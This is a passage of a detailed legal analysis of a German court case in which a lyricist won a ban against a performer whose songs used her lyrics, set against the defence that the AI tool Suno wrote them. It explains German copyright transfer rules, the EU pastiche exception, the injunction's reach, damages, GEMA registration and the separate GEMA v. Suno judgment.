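The defence challenged the lyricist's right to sue. If her rights had passed to Suno's maker, only that company could have objected to the performer's songs.

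German law makes this hard to argue. Under section 29 of the Copyright Act, copyright can pass to someone else only through inheritance, so authors cannot transfer it while they are alive. The rule is based on the idea that copyright protects an author's personal connection to the work as well as the income from it. An author can, however, grant rights of use, which section 31 divides into two kinds. A non-exclusive right allows its holder to use the work alongside the author and anyone else the author permits, while an exclusive right allows its holder to exclude everyone else, normally including the author.

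American contracts often include a clause assigning the copyright itself. German courts usually read such a clause as a grant of rights of use. They also apply German law to decide whether copyright in Germany can be transferred, even if the parties chose another country's law in the contract.

Suno's licence is non-exclusive, so the lyricist could still forbid others to use her words. Even an exclusive licence might not have ended her claim, because German courts let authors who have granted one sue if they still have a legitimate interest of their own, such as royalties that depend on sales. The performer would also have needed permission from Suno's maker to use the lyrics, and none of the accounts mentions any.

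The free-plan rule supports the defence slightly better, because someone could argue that if Suno owns a recording, it also owns the lyrics in it. But users keep their rights in what they enter, and under this reading they would lose those rights whenever the tool sang their words. German law on standard terms, where it applies, also counts against this reading. Customers are not bound by clauses so unusual that they had no reason to expect them, and courts resolve ambiguities against the company that supplied the terms.

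### The appeal court's shorter answer

By Pfitzer's account, the Higher Regional Court did not need any of this, because it based its finding of infringement on the rough version, which was made without Suno.

The court's reason fully answers the argument that Suno helped to create the text and that the company behind Suno therefore acquired rights in it, but it only partly answers the argument about the licence. The producer entered a later version that still contained the draft's most important elements, and a licence for that version must cover those elements too, or the company could not lawfully process them. The court's reason alone does not show that the lyricist kept the right to sue over them. Section 29 and the word "non-exclusive" do show this, so the outcome would have been the same.

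The defence also had a simpler problem if the producer used his own Suno account, as most reports of the case suggest. A contract binds only its parties, and the lyricist would not have accepted Suno's terms. The producer could license her words to Suno only as far as she had allowed him to.

### Lyrics written inside the tool

A songwriter who composes her text directly in Suno's lyrics field has no earlier draft, so a court could not reject the defence based on Suno's terms in the same way as the Frankfurt judges. She should still win on this point, because her copyright arises as she writes, and the licence she grants by submitting the text does not stop her from taking action against anyone else who copies it. She would find it harder to prove which words were hers if Suno changed them immediately.

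A songwriter who asks Suno to write her lyrics will probably lose a copyright claim over them. Unless her own creative influence on the lyrics is clear enough to meet the test that AG München applied to the AI-made logos, she has no copyright for Suno's terms to affect. A paid subscription does not help, because a contract with Suno's maker cannot create a copyright that the law denies.

The defence could be stronger against a songwriter who used another tool whose terms gave the company exclusive rights in everything users enter. If such a clause were valid and she had no remaining financial interest in her text, she might be unable to sue over it. The company could sue the copier instead.

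### Lyrics entered without permission

A producer who enters someone else's lyrics without permission cannot give Suno's maker any rights in them. German law sometimes protects people who rely on appearances. For example, someone who buys a bicycle in good faith from a person who had only borrowed it can become its owner. This protection does not apply to copyright licences, so the company would get no rights even if it had every reason to trust the producer.

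The producer would also break his contract with Suno, because users promise that their submissions infringe nobody's rights and need no further permission (ConductAtlas, 2026). The songwriter could take action against him for copying and changing her text. None of this would help a performer who later copied the song.

More commonly, a lyricist probably hands over her words for a song and neither side mentions AI. Under section 31 of the Copyright Act, if an agreement does not list the permitted uses individually, its purpose determines what the producer may do with the words. Using Suno to make the agreed song may well be within that purpose, especially if the lyricist knew how the producer worked. A perpetual licence for a technology company to train its models on her life story is much harder to justify by that purpose. The company's licence could then be narrower than its terms suggest,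 and the lyricist would have kept more of her rights than the performer's side assumed.

### A two-second sample and the meaning of pastiche

The pastiche defence did not depend on who had written the lyrics or who held the rights. Section 51a of the Copyright Act allows people to copy, distribute and publicly share a published work for caricature, parody or pastiche without asking the author. Lawyers disagreed about how much "pastiche" covered. The IPKat recalls that before the EU's Court of Justice defined the term in 2026, some thought it could excuse nearly every creative reuse of a work.

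The definition came from Moses Pelham's dispute with Kraftwerk over a two-second sample. Kraftwerk had released the sampled track, "Metall auf Metall" ("metal on metal"), in 1977. Twenty years later, Pelham and a co-writer repeated the sample throughout "Nur mir" ("only me"), a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. The legal dispute began in 1999, according to *Metall auf Metall* (Klassen-Rock, 2026). The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for the band in 2004. The case then reached the Federal Court of Justice five times, the Federal Constitutional Court once and the EU's Court of Justice twice.

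The law changed during the case. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the earlier judgments had given too little weight to artistic freedom. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that sampling without permission can infringe the rights of the recording's producer, unless the sample is altered so much that listeners cannot recognise it. It also held that Germany could not keep its general rule allowing the "free use" of older works, because EU law has a closed list of exceptions, which includes pastiche. Germany abolished the old rule and introduced section 51a on 7 June 2021, and the courts then had to decide whether the sample was lawful from that day on.

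On 14 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what a pastiche is. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche must evoke one or more existing works while being noticeably different from them. It must also use some of their characteristic protected elements to create an artistic or creative dialogue with them that is recognisable as such. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement with the original. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not count as pastiche.

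According to The IPKat, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had proposed defining pastiche as an imitation of a work's distinctive style that its maker intends people to recognise, whatever the purpose. The judges made the purpose of dialogue central but did not require proof of the artist's intent. It is enough if someone familiar with the older work can recognise the new one as a pastiche.

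The Federal Court of Justice adopted this definition on 3 September 2026 and ruled for Pelham. When it referred the case to Luxembourg, it had already noted findings by the Hamburg appeal court that supported him. "Nur mir" belongs to a different genre and engages artistically with the rhythm. The rhythm is slower and its metre has shifted, but it remains recognisable as an allusion.

According to the official summary of the judgment, reproduced by Beckmann, if copyright law permits the copying, the owner of the older work normally cannot use unfair competition law's rules against imitation to stop it. A successful pastiche defence would therefore have left the lyricist with little else to rely on.

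### Matching words without a dialogue

The Frankfurt appeal court decided the lyricist's case four weeks later, using the same three elements. The performer's song clearly recalled the older one, since it contained much of the same text. It may also have been noticeably different, because it had music and perhaps verses of its own. The defence failed on the third element. According to Pfitzer, the court held that the performer's side had not explained where and how her song entered a dialogue with the lyrics. Comparing the two texts showed only that they matched.

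The matches did not prove a dialogue with the earlier work, because a plagiarist's text would match too. A new work that copies a passage word for word recalls the old one, and adding a verse makes it different. If recalling the earlier work and differing from it were enough for pastiche, a copier could avoid paying the author by adding material, and the author would lose more as the new song became more successful.

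A party that relies on an exception has to present the facts that support it, so the performer's side had to explain the dialogue, and the judges had no reason to invent an explanation for her. This was still true under the objective test, which did not require her to prove what she had intended. Her lawyers could have pointed to a line that responded to the lyricist's story, a change of narrator or a contrast between the old words and the new music.

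Schlinger reports a harsher version, based on information from the lyricist's law firm, in which the performer's song "obviously" lacked any artistic dialogue with the lyrics. That would be a finding about the song itself, whereas Pfitzer describes a gap in the defence's argument. The difference could matter if the parties continue the dispute in an ordinary lawsuit, because the defence could still fill a gap in its argument, but a better argument would not help if the song contains no response to the original.

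The European test for pastiche depends on what a listener can recognise in the song, so the performer's behaviour before and after the release matters less. She had asked for the rights and been refused, but a person can ask for permission to avoid a dispute and still be entitled to go ahead without it. The US Supreme Court made this point in 1994 about the rap group 2 Live Crew, which released its parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" despite being refused permission. The performer's joke on Instagram that a court might ban her song also could not turn it into a pastiche.

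The exception in Section 51a applies only to published works, and the lyricist had never published the rough version. This probably didn't prevent the performer from relying on the exception, since the elements she took had become public in July with the song. Someone who copied elements found only in an unpublished draft could not rely on it.

The lyricist's lawyer, Götz Schneider-Rothhaar, told Schlinger that this was the first final decision to deal with the specific requirements of pastiche since the Federal Court of Justice's ruling. He may well be right, because the two judgments are only 28 days apart. But he has an interest in presenting his client's case as a landmark, and German courts do not publish all their decisions. This decision also gives other musicians limited guidance, because it establishes that a defendant must do more than use the word "pastiche" and submit two texts,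 but not how much dialogue would have been enough.

### What a lawful borrowing might look like

The lyrics of some answer songs could pass the test. In 1952 the American country singer Kitty Wells had a hit with "It Wasn't God Who Made Honky Tonk Angels", a reply to Hank Thompson's "The Wild Side of Life". Thompson's narrator blames a woman for leaving him for the nightlife, and Wells answers that unfaithful men are to blame. Her title echoes a line from his song to contradict it.

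The invented song about the child practising piano on a kitchen table could get a similar answer. In the original, the neighbours bang on the wall for quiet and the child takes it as a first review. Another songwriter might give one of those neighbours a voice:

> I banged on the wall, I was working nights,
> you took it as your first review.
> Nobody told me you had no piano;
> I'd have knocked in time with you.

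These lines take the joke that makes the original recognisable, including most of its best line, but the speaker, the mood and most of the words are new. They also respond to the original. The neighbour explains the noise and regrets it, and a listener who knows the original will understand these lines as a reply. A German court could reasonably accept this as a pastiche.

Suppose the second songwriter instead copies all four original lines, sets them to a dance beat and adds a chorus about becoming famous. The new song recalls the original and sounds very different, but the copied lines still tell the story of a poor child who wants to play, and using them has saved her from writing a verse herself. The Frankfurt case appears to be closer to this example, although the published accounts do not reproduce the two texts.

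Tributes are harder to judge because the Court of Justice expressly allows them, and a performer could claim that she repeated a stranger's life story out of admiration. But a cover version also recalls a song, differs from it and often honours it. If admiration were enough, musicians could rework any song they liked without permission, and the exception would become the general licence that the Court refused to create. A tribute probably needs a clear sign that the new work is about the old one, such as a verse addressed to its author or a famous line placed where listeners will notice that it is borrowed.

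It is also unclear how much a pastiche may take. The definition refers to "some" of the older work's characteristic elements, which suggests that taking nearly all of them would be too much, but Pelham's two-second sample ran throughout "Nur mir". The IPKat observes that several passages of the April judgment, read in isolation, could support very different positions. It also notes that the Court did not expressly discuss the three-step test, an international rule that exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A judge who applied that test would probably be stricter with a song that competes with the original on the same streaming platforms than with one that responds to the original and sends listeners back to it.

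## What the order forbids and how far it reaches

The Higher Regional Court left both of the performer's songs banned. According to Pfitzer, the performer may not put them on digital platforms with the lyricist's text, or copy, adapt or advertise them. She must also disclose which platforms carried the songs, how many downloads and streams they had, what they earned, and which labels, distribution partners or other third parties were involved.

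The court confirmed the earlier order "im Wesentlichen" (in the main), so it must have changed something, but neither Pfitzer nor Schlinger identifies the change. Appeal judges often tighten the wording of a ban or remove an item from a disclosure list, and either could have happened here. The change was probably minor, since the ban still covers both songs and their advertising.

### The banned acts

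Copying a work and putting it online are separate rights under the Copyright Act, so a ban that covered only streaming would have left the performer free to sell the songs on CD. The ban on adapting them also keeps her from releasing a remix or a version with a few new words. Another Instagram post like the one she used to promote the track would now break the ban on advertising.

Pfitzer's list does not include singing on stage, although the performer had talked about touring with the song. Public performance is also a separate right. For an ordinary cover version, the concert promoter pays GEMA and nobody needs the songwriter's permission. A song that works part of someone else's text into a new piece is not an ordinary cover, so the performer would still need the lyricist's consent. But the lyricist might need another order to stop a concert, because the present one would at most keep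 the performer from advertising the two songs as part of the show.

The ban is also limited to Germany, because German copyright applies only there and nothing in the accounts suggests that the judges applied foreign law. A streaming service can block a song in one country and leave it up in others. International treaties give the lyricist copyright in most other countries too, but she would have to enforce it under each country's law. A distributor may find it simpler to withdraw the songs everywhere.

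If the performer breaks the ban, the lyricist can ask the Regional Court to fine her. The code of civil procedure allows up to €250,000 for each breach, or up to six months in detention, and LG München I (2026), the judgment against Suno's maker, contains the same threat. Courts usually impose far less for a first breach by an individual, and the money goes to the state. The performer has to stop uploading the songs and also ask the platforms to take them down, because German courts expect someone under such a ban to end an ongoing infringement.

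### Disclosure and money

Under section 101 of the Copyright Act, a court can order disclosure in fast proceedings only if the infringement is obvious. The condition exists because nobody can take back information once it is disclosed. If the performer later won a main lawsuit, the songs could return to Spotify, but the lyricist would still know the performer's business partners and earnings.

That condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case. German courts generally call an infringement obvious only if a different result in a main lawsuit is very unlikely. Here the performer's side disputed the lyricist's authorship with an expert opinion, and the judges found only that her account was more likely true than not. They may have considered the opinion so weak that no real doubt remained. Pfitzer does not report how they resolved this, and a defendant in a similar case would have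 good reason to raise the issue.

The lyricist needs the figures if she wants money, because a German court does not award damages in a preliminary injunction. She can claim her own loss, the part of the performer's profit that comes from her text, or the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed for a licence. She would have to show intent or carelessness, and the performer's remarks on Twitch and Instagram and the refused request for the rights would be useful evidence. A performer who honestly believed that a chatbot had written the words could still be careless if she released them without checking.

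The damages may be small. To take invented figures, 200,000 streams at €0.003 each would earn €600, and only part of that would be due to the lyrics. A reasonable licence fee could be higher, but for most unknown songwriters the ban will be worth more than the damages.

### What the performer may still release

The lyricist's rights in the lyrics were enough to stop the whole song, but they do not cover the rest of it once the performer removes the lyrics. German courts extend a ban to later versions that share the core of the forbidden act, so small edits will not avoid the ban.

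| Planned release | Likely position under the order |
|---|---|
| Either song with a few of the borrowed words changed | Banned, because the core of the infringement remains |
| Either song with the borrowed passages cut and the performer's own verses kept | Allowed if nothing creative from the lyricist's text is left |
| The same music with entirely new words | Allowed |
| An instrumental version | Allowed |
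| A new song about a similar life in the performer's own words | Allowed, because copyright does not cover the subject |

The table covers only the lyricist's rights. The accounts do not mention who made the music for the performer's two versions, and a composer or producer working with her could have rights in it.

The second row carries the most risk, because the performer would have to judge which lines are creative enough to be protected. If she guesses wrong, the lyricist can apply for a fine without starting a new case. Replacing all the lyrics would be safer.

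### How long the ban lasts

The ban has no end date, and no ordinary appeal remains. A constitutional complaint is possible in theory, but the Federal Constitutional Court normally expects people to try an ordinary lawsuit first if one could solve their problem. As of early December 2026, no main lawsuit or other later step appears to have become public.

German parties often avoid a main lawsuit with a closing statement ("Abschlusserklärung"), in which the defendant accepts the preliminary ban as permanent. The lyricist's lawyers can ask the performer to sign one. If she does, no court will hold a full trial on who wrote the words, though the two sides may still argue about damages.

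If the performer does not sign, the lyricist has a reason to file a lawsuit herself. Her claims expire three years after the end of the year in which she learned of the infringement, and the performer could then ask the court to lift the ban. For songs released around October 2025, the claims would not expire before the end of 2028, and the injunction proceedings delay that date further.

A preliminary injunction can be much faster than an ordinary lawsuit, and courts often grant one without security. The lyricist had her ban about two months after the performer's release. GEMA filed its lawsuit against Suno on 21 January 2025, according to its press release *Court rules in favour of music creators*, and the judgment came on 31 July 2026. To enforce the main parts of its ban before the judgment is final, GEMA has to put up €150,000 in security for each part, according to LG München I.

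Other German courts are free to disagree with the Frankfurt judges, but the Frankfurt approach could still spread because the person claiming copyright can usually choose among the courts that hear copyright cases. A song put online commercially is available all over Germany, so a lyricist in Hamburg who likes the Frankfurt approach can sue in Frankfurt.

### What lyricists and producers should keep

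Pfitzer advises creators to keep dated drafts and notes. The most useful in a case like this one is a version of the text from before anyone opened an AI tool. The appeal court relied on one, the lyricist's first draft. A message sending that draft to a producer or friend is better evidence than a file on the writer's own computer, because the recipient also has a copy and can confirm the date.

The Decoder adds that creators should document whether and how they used AI. A lyricist who asked a chatbot for rhymes should therefore save the whole conversation as well as the finished verse. The record can weaken her case if it shows that the chatbot wrote the best lines. But parties in a German civil case must tell the truth, and a songwriter who leaves the chatbot out of her affidavit risks prosecution. The record also lets her claim the lines she did write.

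She also needs the material quickly. Many German courts refuse a preliminary injunction to someone who has known about the infringement for more than a month or two, because the wait suggests the matter is not urgent. A songwriter who first has to search old phones for a draft may be too late to get a preliminary injunction.

A producer who enters someone else's lyrics into Suno should have the writer's written consent, which should mention the use of AI. He should also keep the text he received, the text he entered, and the recordings Suno returned. Suno generates two recordings for each request, so its changes to the words may differ between them. If the lyrics become the subject of a court case, he may be the only person besides the writer who can say what the original text was. He also needs a paid plan to release the song commercially. Subscriptions start at $10 a month, according to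 the Munich judgment.

Entering the words of a released song is riskier than entering an unpublished text. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that, for the lawsuit against Suno's maker, GEMA's side entered only the original lyrics, style and title of six well-known songs, using between four and 176 prompts per song. The court still found the protected music in the recordings. It held the company responsible for those outputs, not the people who typed the prompts, but a producer who released such a recording would be responsible for the release.

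### Distributors who receive a takedown demand

An injunction binds only the parties named in it. If the Frankfurt order names the performer alone, no court can fine her distributor for leaving the songs online. The lyricist could seek an order against the distributor too, because delivering a song to streaming platforms can itself infringe copyright. She may already have done so, since The Decoder and Hogan Lovells both describe the December defendant as the distributor.

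EU law protects companies that only store their users' uploads from liability, as long as they act once they know of an infringement. A distributor that contracts with artists and delivers their recordings to Spotify under a label's name is less likely to qualify. Even a company that qualifies must decide what to do when a songwriter complains and the artist replies that a chatbot wrote the words.

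After the Frankfurt decisions, an artist's reply that AI wrote the lyrics is a poor reason to keep a song online. That argument failed in both courts, even with a supporting expert opinion. But neither court ruled that everyone who claims to have written a text is right, and someone could send a takedown demand over lyrics that a chatbot actually wrote. A distributor can ask the songwriter for the early draft and the release credit, and ask the artist for evidence more specific than a detector score. The distributor has little left to check if the songwriter already has a court order over the same recording.

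When the evidence is unclear, a distributor will usually find it cheaper to take the song down for a while than to defend it in court. The artist then loses streams in the weeks when a new song earns most. An artist with a good case can press the distributor to restore the song, and someone who carelessly makes an unfounded copyright claim may owe damages. Neither is much comfort to an independent musician if those weeks have already passed.

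### Registration with GEMA

The lyricist says she was reported to GEMA as the author of the lyrics. Pfitzer does not mention who, if anyone, is listed there as the composer. According to the Munich court, GEMA manages rights that composers, lyricists and publishers have transferred to it. If Suno generated the melody from a description of genre and mood, there is probably no composer's right to transfer to GEMA.

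A song with human words and an AI tune should not need a human composer on its registration. The closest older example is a modern text sung to a folk tune, where the lyricist has rights in the words and anyone may use the music. A producer who composed part of the music may have a share to register, but choosing the better of two recordings does not make him a composer. If he registers as one on that basis, he claims money that would otherwise go to other members, and GEMA could demand it back.

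How much the lyricist receives for such a song depends on GEMA's distribution rules, which its members can change, and is a separate question from whether she has copyright. Anyone who registers a partly AI-made work should check the current rules and state which parts people wrote. Failing to disclose the AI's part would also give an opponent in a later lawsuit an easy way to attack the songwriter's honesty.

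The lack of a composer could also matter to a bar or club. German courts presume that GEMA represents the rights in popular music played in public, so a venue that wants to play an instrumental version of a Suno tune without paying may have to show that no GEMA member composed it. If the venue plays the song with its lyrics and GEMA manages the lyricist's rights, GEMA can ask for payment even if no member composed the music.

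### The Munich case against Suno's maker

GEMA's lawsuit against Suno's maker is separate from the Frankfurt case, though the two are easy to confuse because the Munich Regional Court heard GEMA's case on 9 March 2026, the day before the Frankfurt ruling made English-language news. GEMA's case concerned whether the company may train its tool on existing songs and reproduce them, and it dealt with melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement rather than lyrics. On 31 July 2026 the court largely ruled for GEMA (case 42 O 763/25). According to SKW Schwarz, it applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected the company's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. The company must disclose its use of the works and its revenue since July 2023, and it owes damages. The judgment was not final in mid-August, and GEMA's earlier win against OpenAI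 over song lyrics is under appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court (case 6 U 3662/25 e; Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Even if both companies win on appeal, the lyricist keeps her ban, because it does not depend on how anyone trained the tool.
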